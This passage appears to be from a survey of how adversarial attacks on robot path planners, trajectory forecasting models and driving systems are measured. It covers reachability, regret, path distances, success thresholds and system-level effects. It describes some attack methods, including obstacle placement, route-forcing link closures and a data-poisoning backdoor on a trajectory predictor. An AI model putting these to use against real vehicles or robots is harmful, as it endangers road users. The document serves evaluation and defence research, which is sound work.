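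| Does A* find a route? | Does the planner's path reach the goal? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Check the path for collisions, then compare its cost with that of the A* route |
| Yes | No | The planner failed |
| No | No | The attacker closed off the goal, and no planner could have reached it |
| No | Yes | The path goes through an obstacle |

Running A* on the original map as well shows whether the goal was reachable before the attack.

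Exact searches are impractical for a robot arm with seven joints because it has so many possible positions. In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) placed small boxes around such an arm. They defined an attack as successful if no collision-free path remained, but they measured how often a planner found a path within five seconds. Their planners try random arm positions and connect those with a clear motion between them, so they can find a path but can't prove that none exists.

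With five boxes, each 5 cm wide, three planners in three scenes found no path in any of their 500 runs. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the boxes had blocked every path. With fewer boxes, a failure is weaker evidence that no path exists. In one scene with three boxes, a planner succeeded in 22.4% of its runs. If all the runs posed the same problem, a path existed and the planner missed it in the other 77.6%. With a single randomly placed box, the planners failed in between 2% and 25% of runs. "No path found in five seconds" would be a more accurate name for a failure, and rerunning the failures with a longer time limit would show how much the limit matters.

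Evaluators also have to decide which map to search for a route. When Lou and colleagues fooled the map-drawing model, the real road stayed open. If A* correctly finds no route on the false map, the fault is in the map, not the planner. The attack still made the whole system fail, because the car could have reached its goal. Evaluators can find out whether the planner was at fault by searching the map it received, but they need the true map to tell whether the journey was possible.

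### Regret and cost ratio

Many attacked paths reach the goal, but by a longer route than necessary. To measure this, let c(p) be the cost of the planner's path p, such as its length, and let c* be the cost of the cheapest route on the same map. Then

regret = c(p) − c*

cost ratio = c(p) ÷ c*

In the grid example, the shortest route around the obstacle at (3,0) has four straight steps and two diagonal ones, so c* = 4 + 2√2 ≈ 6.83. The fork has six diagonal steps and a length of 6√2 ≈ 8.49.

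| Attacked output | Length | Regret | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6.83 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork | 8.49 | 1.66 | 1.24 |
| Stopped path | 2 | undefined | undefined |
| Straight line, through the obstacle | 6 | undefined | undefined |

The measures apply only to paths that reach the goal without a collision. For the other two paths, the formula would give a regret of −4.83 for the stopped path, the best score in the table, and −0.83 for the path through the obstacle. No valid path can be shorter than the shortest route, so a negative regret means that the path is invalid or that the search for the shortest route went wrong.

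Regret is measured in metres or seconds, and the ratio makes trips of different lengths comparable. An extra 1.66 is 24% on this short trip but would be about 2% on one ten times as long.

Regret also helps to separate the harm that the obstacle does to everyone from the harm that the planner does to itself. The clean path had a length of 6 and the fork has 8.49, an increase of 2.49. In general,

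increase in cost = increase in c* + increase in regret

For the fork, the path is 2.49 longer than the clean path. The obstacle accounts for 0.83 of this, which even a perfect planner would have to travel, and the planner's poor choice of route adds the other 1.66. The detour is 0.83 longer than the clean path, all because of the obstacle.

Wang and colleagues don't report path costs, so readers can't tell how many of their forks and detours were longer than necessary.

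A path's cost can be misleading if it is calculated on a falsified map. If an attack erases a road edge, the planner can take a shortcut across the real kerb, and the route appears to have a lower cost. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) counts a plan as unsafe when the A* route has a higher cost on the attacked map than on the clean one. That rule would miss such a shortcut, but the paper separately measures plans that cross a road edge. Its count of "false stops" includes both plans that end more than 5 m short of the goal and plans that stray more than 3.5 m sideways from the clean path, so a car that reaches the goal by another lane could count as having stopped.

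Lou and colleagues define an unsafe plan differently, as one that crosses a real road edge. By that definition, a second version of their attack, which made the road appear to turn too early, raised the rate of unsafe plans from 10% to 27% with a flashlight and to 21% with a patch. Both papers call their measure "UPTR", but the numbers aren't comparable.

### Attacks on classical planners

An exact planner has no regret, because it always returns a lowest-cost route on the map it receives. An attacker can still raise the cost of that route. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) tested this on D* Lite, an algorithm that finds shortest routes and repairs them when the map changes. The robot moved through random mazes without diagonal steps, and the attacker added walls while the robot was moving.

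To choose where to put a wall, Vie and colleagues solved 500 random mazes and tried a wall at every cell of each route. They saved the 3 × 3 pattern of cells around each of the most damaging walls. During an attack, the program searched for these patterns just ahead of the robot.

| What the attacker knew | Success, one wall | Success, two walls | Extra steps, one wall | Extra steps, two walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
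| The robot's next move and its distance estimate | 66.86% | 82.65% | 2.48 | 4.62 |
| Its distance estimate only | 57.53% | 79.73% | 2.27 | 4.44 |
| Neither | 60.41% | 82.75% | 2.53 | 5.48 |

Knowing more about the planner made little difference to the success rate, probably because a robot in a maze has so few possible moves. An attack counted as successful if the route became longer or the robot could no longer find one. Without diagonal steps, a longer route adds at least two steps, so the success rate counts a two-step delay the same as a robot that never arrives.

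When walls appear during the journey, even a perfect planner can have regret. Suppose a robot walks 10 m into a tunnel, finds it newly blocked, walks back and takes another route of 30 m. It has walked 50 m, and the best route on the final map was 30 m, so its regret is 20 m, although it made the best choice at every moment given what it knew. A fairer comparison would be with an exact planner that learns of each wall when the robot does.

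Vie and colleagues also attacked Fast Downward, a general planner for tasks such as directing aircraft on the ground at an airport. The attacker removed individual actions, such as moving a particular plane along a particular stretch, from the thousands that might be available. "Unsolvable" in this table means the planner found no plan for any of the test problems.

| Task | Success rate, up to 4 actions removed | Extra cost, 1 removed | Extra cost, 4 removed | Extra cost, 10 removed |
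|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 85.71% | 0.21 | 8.57 | 14.5 |
| Floortile | 95.00% | 2.6 | 5.05 | 3.35 |
| Hiking | 75.00% | 2.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Tetris | 70.59% | 9.18 | 16.47 | 23.29 |
| Data network | 41.67% | 56.75 | 73.83 | 120.16 |
| Airport | 100% | 4.72 | Unsolvable | Unsolvable |
| Openstacks | 100% | Unsolvable | Unsolvable | Unsolvable |

In two of these tasks, the average extra cost falls as the attack removes more actions. When removals increase from four to ten, it drops from 5.05 to 3.35 in Floortile and from 2.2 to 1.05 in Hiking. The likely reason is that the average leaves out problems that have become unsolvable, so the worst-affected problems drop out as the attack gets stronger. Assigning a fixed cost to each failure keeps those problems in the average, but the result then depends on the cost chosen. It is safer to report the share of failures separately and to compare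 costs only on problems that the planner solved at every attack strength.

The data-network task, which involves moving and processing data on a set of servers, had the lowest success rate but by far the largest average increases in cost. When the attacker removed six actions, however, the average cost fell by 7. Removing actions can't lower the minimum possible cost, so the planner's regret must have fallen by at least 7. Fast Downward, as Vie and colleagues configured it, doesn't guarantee a minimum-cost plan. They suggest that removing the actions led it to search a part of the problem where it found better plans. The planner's ordinary regret was large enough to hide the effect of the attack.

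An "unsolvable" result is less certain here than in the mazes because, as Vie and colleagues point out, even sophisticated planners can fail to find a plan that exists.

Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, measured extra cost as time lost. Their malicious program added one false obstacle to a robot's cost map, the grid that records where the robot can travel. It tried the obstacle at each step of the planned path, ran A* again each time, and kept the position that made the new path longest. The researchers chose an obstacle size that would not block every route, so the goal stayed reachable.

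| Setting | Average delay | Increase in travel time | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse, 23 destinations | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Real robot, tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Real robot, turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| Real robot, T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |

The success rates are nearly useless for comparing these settings. The attack on the turn counts as 100% successful, although it delayed the robot by less than a quarter of a second. With three clean and three attacked runs, a difference that small could be ordinary variation. Szvoren and colleagues call the size of the delay a more meaningful measure.

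They conclude that the robustness of A* depends on the surroundings as well as the algorithm. In the formula for the increase in cost, A* has no regret on the map it receives, so the whole increase in path length comes from how much longer the next-best route is. In the tunnel, that route was much longer. The robot took it because it had planned perfectly on a false map, although the original route was actually open. Its cost was about 1.86 times that of the undisturbed journey.

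### The price of forcing a route

An attacker may want the robot or driver to take a particular route, such as one past a toll booth. In *PATHATTACK*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who closes links in a network, such as roads or data connections, at a price for each. The attack succeeds when the attacker's chosen route is the only shortest one between its two ends. Because that route stays open, the goal is always reachable and a planner that takes the route has no regret, so neither reachability nor regret would reveal the attack. Miller and colleagues instead measure the total price of the closures. A higher total means the network is harder to manipulate.

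The grid example shows the difference between exploiting a planner's mistakes and changing which route is shortest. After the attacker placed a single obstacle, a faulty planner took the fork through (3,3), where an exact planner would have taken a detour. To make an exact planner take the fork, the attacker could block the six cells from (3,−3) to (3,2). The fork would then be the only shortest route, because every route to the goal has to cross that column, and any route that crosses it above (3,3) or below (3,−3) is longer. The exact planner's path would have a length of 8.49 and a regret of 0.

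PATHATTACK looks for the cheapest set of closures in a loop:

1. Find the shortest route apart from the chosen one. If it is longer than the chosen route, stop.
2. Otherwise, add it to a list of routes to cut.
3. Find a cheap set of links that cuts every route on the list without touching the chosen one, close those links, and start again.

In more than 20,000 experiments on networks including roads, a power grid and links between web pages, the most accurate version of this method found the lowest-cost attack over 98% of the time. It first solves an easier problem in which the attacker can close a fraction of a link. The lowest cost in the easier problem can't exceed the lowest cost in the original, so if the solution closes only whole links, it also solves the original problem. On road networks, a crude method that repeatedly closed the lowest-cost link on the current shortest route did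 almost as well, so an attacker there would gain little from the better algorithm.

Tang and colleagues use a similar measure for robot arms, the number of boxes needed to stop a planner from finding any path in time. For one planner in one scene, random placement needed an average of 50.8 boxes, an earlier attack 12.4, and their own attack 4.1. The arm and the scene were the same each time, so a measure like this depends on how good the attack is. Unless someone has proved that no attack can succeed with fewer boxes, the true minimum may be lower.

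An evaluator can greatly overestimate the lowest cost of an attack. In *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*, Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2022) extended the problem to attackers who want traffic to use one particular link, such as a toll road, but don't care about the rest of the route. They proved that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. They also showed how an obvious method can overestimate it. Suppose an evaluator takes the current shortest route over the toll road and calculates the cost of forcing traffic onto exactly that route. If the route shares a link with 20 competing routes, that link has to stay open, so the attacker must cut the competitors separately, at a cost of, say, 5 each, or 100 in total. But closing the shared link might cost only 1 and still send everyone over the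 toll road by a slightly different route.

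## How far did the path move, and when is that far enough to count?

Regret doesn't apply to a forecast of another car's movement, because the forecasting model isn't choosing a route. Studies of attacks on trajectory prediction instead report the distance in metres between the attacked output and a reference. But there are several ways to measure the distance between two paths, and they can rank the same attacks differently.

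### Five distances between paths

Let aₜ be the position at time step t in the attacked output, cₜ the position at the same step in the reference, and T the number of steps. The two most common measures are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖aₜ − cₜ‖

FDE = ‖a_T − c_T‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance. FDE measures only the error at the last step. ADE weights every step equally, so a brief, large error can give the same value as a small error throughout. Both compare positions at the same moment, so a robot that follows exactly the right path a little late still has an error.

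Three other measures ignore some or all of the timing:

- The Hausdorff distance takes each point on either path, finds the nearest point on the other path, and returns the largest of these gaps. It ignores both timing and order.
- The discrete Fréchet distance ignores timing but keeps the order. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, each stepping from point to point. Either may pause, but neither may turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.
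- Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows the same pauses, but it adds up the gaps at every stage of the walk and returns the smallest possible total. It also ignores timing, and the total tends to grow with the number of points.

In symbols, with a and c for points on the two paths and W for the list of pairs that such a walk produces:

Hausdorff = max( maxₐ min_c ‖a − c‖, max_c minₐ ‖a − c‖ )

Fréchet = the minimum over all W of the largest ‖a − c‖ in W

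DTW = the minimum over all W of the sum of ‖a − c‖ in W

The next table gives all five distances from the clean path in the grid example. ADE needs a position at every step, so the stopped robot stays at (2,0) until the end. The last two rows are new and use a map with no obstacle. One robot waits one step, then follows the clean path. The other drives to (4,0), reverses to (2,0) and drives on to the goal. In both cases, the clean robot waits at the goal until the other arrives.

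| Output | ADE | FDE | Hausdorff | Fréchet | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | 1.29 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Stopped path | 1.43 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Late start | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing | 1.09 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The fork and the stopped path have a similar ADE, but only the fork reaches the goal. FDE clearly distinguishes them, but it is zero for every path in the table that reaches the goal, whatever route it takes.

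The late robot has about five times the ADE of the detour, although it drives exactly along the clean path. The delay hardly matters in an empty warehouse, but at a crossroads one step could decide whether a car passes behind another or hits it, and the three measures that ignore timing would all be zero. The Hausdorff distance is also zero when the robot reverses, because it still visits the same cells.

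DTW also breaks the triangle inequality, so the earlier limit on how much an attack can change a model's error isn't guaranteed. Suppose robot A stands at 0 m for one step, robot B at 1 m for one step, and robot C at 1 m for three steps. The DTW distance is 1 from A to B and 0 from B to C, but 3 from A to C.

None of the five distances takes account of the obstacle, so all of them are zero for the planner that overlooks it.

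### The direction of the error

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, published the first attack on models that forecast the movements of nearby cars. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left gains nothing from an error to the right, so they added a measure with a direction:

D = (1/T) · Σₜ (pₜ − sₜ) · rₜ

Here pₜ is the predicted position, sₜ is the real one, and rₜ is a vector of length 1 that points left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the car's real direction of travel. The dot product of the error and rₜ keeps only the part of the error in that direction. This separates the fork from the stopped path, which looked alike by ADE. If we use the clean path in place of the real one, the fork deviates by 1.29 leftward and 0 forward, and the stopped path by 0 leftward and −1.43 forward.

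Errors can cancel because the measure has a sign. A forecast that is off by 3 m to the left and then 3 m to the right has an average deviation of zero. Errors also cancel between scenes. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic recordings, the GRIP++ model's clean forecasts had an ADE of 1.97 m but an average leftward deviation of only −0.01 m.

The sign can also show that an attack improved a forecast. On NGSIM, a set of highway recordings, GRIP++ placed cars an average of 5.30 m behind their real positions before the attack. An attack designed to push the forecasts forwards left them 3.76 m behind. It moved the forecasts 1.5 m in the intended direction, which on average brought them closer to the cars' real positions.

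### Which side of the obstacle

Which side of an obstacle a path passes sometimes matters more than how far the path moved. On the grid, one shortest route passes above the obstacle through (3,1), and its mirror image passes below through (3,−1). The ADE between these two detours is only 0.29, whereas the ADE between the upper detour and the fork is 1.14, even though the upper detour and the fork both pass above the obstacle.

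*Entanglement-Free Trajectory Planning for Tethered Mobile Robots with a Slack Tether* (2026) covers robots that trail a cable, which can tangle if the robot passes an obstacle on the wrong side. It uses the standard definition that two paths with the same ends belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. To find a path's class, the method draws a ray outwards from each obstacle and records which rays the path crosses. If the ray from (3,0) points straight up, the upper detour and the fork cross it, but the lower detour doesn't.

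*SHINE* (2024), a paper on robots in crowds, tests a closely related property called homology. It joins one path to the reverse of the other to make a loop. The loop scores 0 if it doesn't enclose the obstacle and 1 or −1 if it does.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Driven Trajectory Optimization for Modelling Controllable Interactions Within Multi-Vehicle Scenario*, describe a third method, the winding angle. Imagine standing on the obstacle and turning to keep the robot in view. For the upper detour and the fork you make half a turn clockwise, and for the lower detour half a turn anticlockwise. As Ma and colleagues point out, the angle jumps if a path slides gradually across the obstacle. An attack that improves by small steps would therefore get no guidance from it until the path crossed over. They replace it with a quantity that changes smoothly:

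M = x · (dy/dt) − y · (dx/dt)

x and y are the robot's position relative to the obstacle at the moment when it is closest. The sign of M gives the side, and a value near zero means that the path is close to switching. A robot that moves right at speed 1 has M = −1 if it passes 1 above the obstacle and M = 1 if it passes 1 below.

These methods need a valid reference, and the clean path on the grid isn't one because it runs through the new obstacle instead of passing it on one side. A change of side also isn't necessarily harmful, since the two detours are equally short.

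The winding angle also works for two moving cars. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, add up the changes in the direction from one car to the other. When two cars meet at a junction, the line between them turns clockwise or anticlockwise depending on which car goes first. Their example compares two forecasts with similar final errors, only one of which correctly predicts which car gives way.

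### How far attacks move forecasts

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, with 100 scenes from each. The attacker could shift each position in a nearby car's recent track by up to 1 m. On average, the attacks raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. Attacks aimed in a particular direction produced average errors of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m lengthwise. An average deviation of more than 1.85 m, half the width of a lane, occurred in 62.2% of attacks.

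Percentage increases depend heavily on how accurate the model was before the attack. On Apolloscape, the ADE of GRIP++ rose from 1.97 m to 7.14 m, or 262%. On NGSIM, it rose from 7.29 m to 9.24 m, or 27%. The NGSIM model's forecasts were already poor before the attack, so the smaller percentage doesn't necessarily mean it was much more robust.

The 1.85 m limit applies to the average error over the forecast, so it can indicate a lane change even though it seems low. If a forecast drifts sideways at a steady rate, its final error is nearly twice its average error. An average of 1.85 m then puts the last position more than 3 m to the side, probably in another lane. This reasoning doesn't apply to errors along the direction of travel, which the 62.2% appears to include.

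The share also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do and for how long the attack has to work. These are the results for Apolloscape:

| Attack | Increase in ADE | Average error sideways | Average error lengthwise | Deviations over 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of up to 1 m, one forecast | 239% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| Shifts of up to 0.2 m, one forecast | 86% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |
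| Shifts of up to 1 m, every forecast for 3 seconds | 142% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |

A car constantly makes new forecasts, so an attack that spoils only one of them may achieve little. Spoiling every forecast for three seconds is harder because the same track has to mislead the model each time. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where a three-second attack would make the victim brake hard.

The ranking of the last two rows depends on the measure. The three-second attack raises ADE more than the 0.2 m attack does, but pushes fewer forecasts past the threshold.

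### Choosing a threshold

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that trajectory prediction has "no binary judgement of attack success". Many researchers still report a success rate, which requires a threshold like the four-cell limit that separated forks from detours.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes an attack that corrupts a model's training data so that a particular driving pattern later triggers a false forecast. The attack counted as successful if, when the pattern was present, the corrupted model's error was more than 1 m greater than a clean model's on the same input. On inputs without the pattern, the limit on added error was 0.5 m, because the victim might notice a loss of accuracy smaller than 1 m.

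Other studies set a limit for the victim's own car. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used the same 0.735 m limit for highways as Sato and Chen's later study of lane detection, and a lower one for local roads. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) studies attacks on a car's estimate of its own position and a defence that stops the car.

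| Study | What moves | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Forecast (average in one direction) | 1.85 m | Half of a 3.7 m lane |
| Li and colleagues | Forecast (average in one direction) | 2 m sideways, 3 m lengthwise | City lanes are usually less than 4 m wide |
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Forecast (increase in ADE or FDE) | 1 m | Space on each side of a 1.7 m car in a 3.7 m lane |
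| Sato and colleagues | The victim's car | 0.735 m on highways, 0.285 m on local roads, within 2.5 s | The car reaches the lane line before an average driver reacts |
| *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* | The victim's car | 0.7 m | The car straddles the lane line |
| The same study | The victim's car | 1.3 m on local roads, 1.9 m on highways | The attacker's goal |

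Most of these numbers come from the width of a lane, but they aren't interchangeable. The victim's car is touching the line once it moves 0.735 m sideways, but when its forecast of another car is wrong by 0.735 m, neither car has left its path yet. The 1 m limit is also based on how far a car can move sideways, but ADE and FDE include lengthwise errors, which don't take a car out of its lane.

Even with the limit fixed at 1 m, the success rate depends on the error measure. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that their attack on the LaPred model succeeded in 77% of cases by average displacement error (ADE) and 93% by final displacement error (FDE). Forecast errors usually grow with time, so the final error is more likely than the average to exceed the limit.

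The number of successful attacks also depends on whether the limit applies to the largest deviation or the final one. With the defence in the localisation study, four highway attacks pushed the car more than 0.7 m sideways, but the car was back inside its lane by the time it stopped. An evaluator could count all four as successes using the largest deviation, or none using the final one.

A success rate doesn't show how far each forecast moved. Suppose attack A moves ten forecasts by 1.9 m each, while attack B moves five by 1.8 m and five by 10 m.

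| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 1.9 m | 5.9 m |
| Success rate at 1 m | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate at 1.85 m | 100% | 50% |
| Success rate at 2 m | 0% | 50% |

Attack A looks twice as effective as attack B with a success threshold of 1.85 m, but useless with a threshold of 2 m. Plotting the success rate for every possible threshold avoids this problem. The area under that curve equals the average distance, so the same graph gives both the success rates and the average.

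A threshold can also determine the distances that a study reports. DTP-Attack, by Li and colleagues, starts with a random track that already pushes the forecast past the threshold. It then moves the track back towards the real one in small steps, keeping the forecast just past the threshold. The average deviations were therefore close to the thresholds, at 2.01 to 2.33 m for sideways attacks with a threshold of 2 m and 3.01 to 3.21 m for lengthwise attacks with a threshold of 3 m. The change in the input is more informative because it shows how little the attacker has to alter the track. In one example, this change fell from 9.48 m for the first random track to 0.29 m after 2,007 attempts.

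Studies may also use different miss thresholds, and the difference can be hard to spot. Yin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested GRIP++ on Apolloscape and found a clean ADE of 1.66 m and a clean FDE of 3.18 m. But the first study counted 2% of clean forecasts as misses, and the second counted 8%. Since the average errors are identical, the two studies probably defined a miss differently. Their miss rates under attack, 26% and 61%, are therefore a poor guide to which attack is stronger.

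### When the model makes several forecasts

Many models return several forecasts for the same car, since it might turn or go straight. A common score uses only the best of them:

minADE = the smallest ADE among the k forecasts

Scoring only the best of several forecasts avoids penalising a model for including possibilities that didn't happen, but it can hide nearly all the damage from an attack. Suppose a model makes 20 forecasts, each with an error of 0.5 m, and an attack raises the error of 19 of them to 10 m. The average error rises from 0.5 m to about 9.5 m, but the best-of-20 score stays at 0.5 m and shows no effect. The victim's planner can't pick out the one good forecast, because the other car's future path is still unknown.

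Hugenholtz and colleagues found a milder version of this problem without any attack. They tested AgentFormer, a model that made five forecasts for each scene, on 41 pairs of cars whose paths crossed. At least one of the five forecasts had the cars crossing in the correct order 89.3% of the time, but the most probable forecast did so only 74.0% of the time. A simple rule that every car keeps its speed and direction gave the correct order 80.6% of the time.

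When a scene has several cars, evaluators can also pick the best forecast for each car separately or the best forecast for the whole scene. Picking separately is more lenient, because it can combine forecasts that don't belong together. For example, it can take car A's path from a forecast in which car B waits, and car B's path from a forecast in which car A waits.

Zhang and colleagues score only the most probable forecast, as do Li and colleagues. This avoids the leniency of best-of-k, but it can exaggerate a small change. If a model gives 51% to "straight on" and 49% to "left", an attack that swaps those numbers moves the top forecast by many metres, although each probability has changed by only two percentage points. Schumann and colleagues average the error over all 100 forecasts from their model, which avoids both problems but penalises the model for every alternative it includes. A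 careful evaluator would report the best-of-k error, the error of the most probable forecast and the average error, each before and after the attack.

### Could a car have driven the attacked track?

Limiting how far the attacker may shift each position doesn't guarantee that a car could drive the resulting track. A car's acceleration is roughly

(pₜ₊₁ − 2pₜ + pₜ₋₁) ÷ Δt²

where Δt is the time between positions. Shifting the middle position by δ therefore changes the acceleration by 2δ/Δt². If δ is 0.2 m and the recording has two positions per second, the change is 1.6 m/s², which is gentle braking. With ten positions per second, the same shift changes the acceleration by 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity.

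Schumann and colleagues used ten positions per second in their study of left turns. As well as the error, they measured how often the forecast had the turning car hit an oncoming automated car. The table covers the attacks that tried to make the average or final error as large as possible:

| Attack | ADE | Predicted collisions | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 1.5% | 0.5 m/s² |
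| Shifts positions directly | 3.4–4.0 m | 0.7–1.1% | 47–56 m/s² |
| Changes acceleration and steering | 0.7–1.1 m | 1.4–1.7% | 1.4–1.8 m/s² |
| Same, with a drivable future | 0.2–0.6 m | 2.1% | 0.9–1.1 m/s² |

The physically impossible tracks moved the forecasts furthest, but they made the model predict fewer collisions than it did without an attack. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a large error often turns into a very wide turn, which misses the oncoming car. The differences between the collision rates are small, but they give no sign that a larger displacement means more danger. (One FDE in the paper, 3.447 m for the first position attack, is probably a copying error, since it is lower than that attack's ADE and identical to the ADE of the next one.)

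The same study includes an attack that does not show up in ADE. The attacker steers towards a collision while keeping the forecast unchanged. In the version that changes acceleration and steering, 72% of the altered tracks ended in a collision with the oncoming car, but only 1.8% of the model's forecasts contained one. The ADE was 0.11 to 0.12 m, about the same as with no attack. ADE here compares the forecast with the original recording, which the attacker no longer follows. The error would presumably be larger if it were measured against the track the attacker actually drives.

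To keep attacked tracks realistic, Zhang and colleagues limited speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration to within three standard deviations of each dataset's average. When Schumann and colleagues applied these limits to their left turns, the average accelerations were still 36 to 49 m/s². They think the limits were too loose because their recordings included several crashes. It is safer to change the acceleration and steering and then calculate the positions from them, because every track then obeys the same equations of motion as a car.

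Yin and colleagues find the positions that would mislead the model most, then simulate a driver who tries to follow them with a limited steering rate. Even with this limit, their attack raised ADE by 120% and FDE by 82%. Li and colleagues impose no physical limits during the search, but count an attack as successful only if its final track passes a check with a vehicle model.

An attacked track that a car could drive may still be detectable. Zhang and colleagues noticed that acceleration keeps changing in attacked tracks. A simple rule based on this caught 88% of them, but it also flagged 27% of normal tracks.

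### Similar clean errors, different attacked errors

A small clean error doesn't mean that a model will resist attack. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, trained three models to predict the path of their own car at three junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. One was a simple neural network, one was a transformer, and the third had the same design as the simple network but learned partly by trying to fool a second network that judged whether its paths looked human. Without an attack, all had final errors below 0.09 m. These were the final errors after a ten-step attack:

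| Model | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 5.30 m | 7.99 m | 5.88 m | 6.39 m |
| Transformer | 6.80 m | 5.36 m | 6.81 m | 6.32 m |
| Network trained against a judge | 5.85 m | 7.97 m | 5.27 m | 6.36 m |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the models have "markedly different robustness profiles". The gaps between models at a single junction are as large as 2.6 m, but each model is the best at one of the three junctions, and their averages are almost equal. A test at only one junction could therefore have made any of them look the most robust.

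Plausibility is again a question in this study. Each model receives 97 numbers that describe its car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and the attacker may change every number by up to 0.05. For a position in metres, that is only 5 cm. But some of the numbers are yes-or-no entries for whether another road user is present, and no driver could change those by 0.05.

Another of the numbers is the lane's curvature. If it is in the usual unit, 1/m, a change of 0.05 turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 m. A car that followed this bend for 16 m would end up about 6 m to the side of the straight lane. Mohan and colleagues don't report which inputs caused the errors, so some of the 5 to 8 m may be the model's correct response to the changed curvature.

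## Does a changed path change what the vehicle does?

Distances and regret describe the output of one model, which is the component level. At the system level, the evaluator checks whether the whole vehicle stopped, left its lane or hit something. A vehicle may brake dangerously hard because of a small error at the component level, or drive exactly as it would have anyway despite a forecast that is wrong by 6 m.

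### How an error travels through a driving system

Many driving systems are chains of separate programs. A detector finds objects in each camera image, and a tracker links detections from successive images. A predictor forecasts where tracked objects will go, a planner chooses the car's own trajectory, and a controller turns that trajectory into steering and braking. Every stage after the detector can absorb or amplify errors from earlier stages.

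| Stage | How it can absorb an error | How it can amplify an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Remembers an object that the detector misses for a few images | Deletes the object after enough misses in a row |
| Predictor | Gives little weight to one odd position | Projects a small change in speed several seconds ahead |
| Planner | Ignores objects that stay out of the car's way | Brakes hard when a forecast crosses the car's path |
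| Controller and car | React too slowly for a brief error to matter | Move the car, so the next images show the road from a different place |

Suppose a simple predictor receives another car's position every half second and forecasts its path at constant velocity. If an attacker shifts the latest position by 0.2 m, the car's apparent velocity changes by 0.4 m/s. The forecast for 3 seconds later is then wrong by 1.4 m, seven times the original shift.

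Replanning can have the opposite effect. In the grid example, suppose the robot replans after every step and the attack keeps it on the fork for only a few steps. The planner then returns a shortest path from the robot's current position, so the robot need not follow the whole fork.

| Steps under attack | Robot's position when the attack ends | Length of the whole journey | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
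| 1 | (1,1) | 6.83 | 0 |
| 2 | (2,2) | 7.66 | 0.83 |
| 3 | (3,3) | 8.49 | 1.66 |

An open-loop test of the first attacked output would score the whole fork, giving a regret of 1.66. But from (1,1) the robot can still complete one of the 18 shortest routes, so an attack that lasts one step causes no regret.

### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Until 2023, researchers who hid road objects from a car's detector usually reported only how often the detector missed them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from the detector made the car drive past it. The study used three published attacks that put a printed pattern on the sign, and tested five pairings of these attacks with four detectors.

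They printed full-size signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. Then they ran a simulated car and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the car's software included a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

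The detectors missed the attacked signs between 5.2% and 71.2% of the time, depending on the combination. Yet the car stopped at the line in all ten runs for each combination at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph).

The attacks worked at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v² ÷ 2a. At 6 m/s², that is about 10 m from 25 mph, 15 m from 30 mph and 20 m from 35 mph. One attack on the detector YOLO v3 hid the sign completely beyond 25 m, but between 15 m and 20 m the detector still found it in 90.4% of images. At 30 mph, the tracker therefore picked up the sign while the car could still brake in time.

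The tracker also makes occasional misses harmless. With Apollo's settings, it deletes an object only after six misses in a row. If the detector misses the sign with probability m in each image, independently of the others, the chance that six particular images are all misses is m⁶:

| Chance of a miss in each image | Chance of six misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 9.6% | Less than one in a million |
| 50% | 1.6% |
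| 90% | 53% |

An attack that hides the sign in half the images therefore achieves very little, although a 50% success rate sounds alarming.

Wang and colleagues deleted detections independently in each image, which probably made the simulated car safer than a real one. Successive video images look almost the same, so a pattern that fools the detector in one image is likely to fool it again in the next. Real misses would therefore come in longer runs than the simulated ones, and a tracker drops an object after a run of misses.

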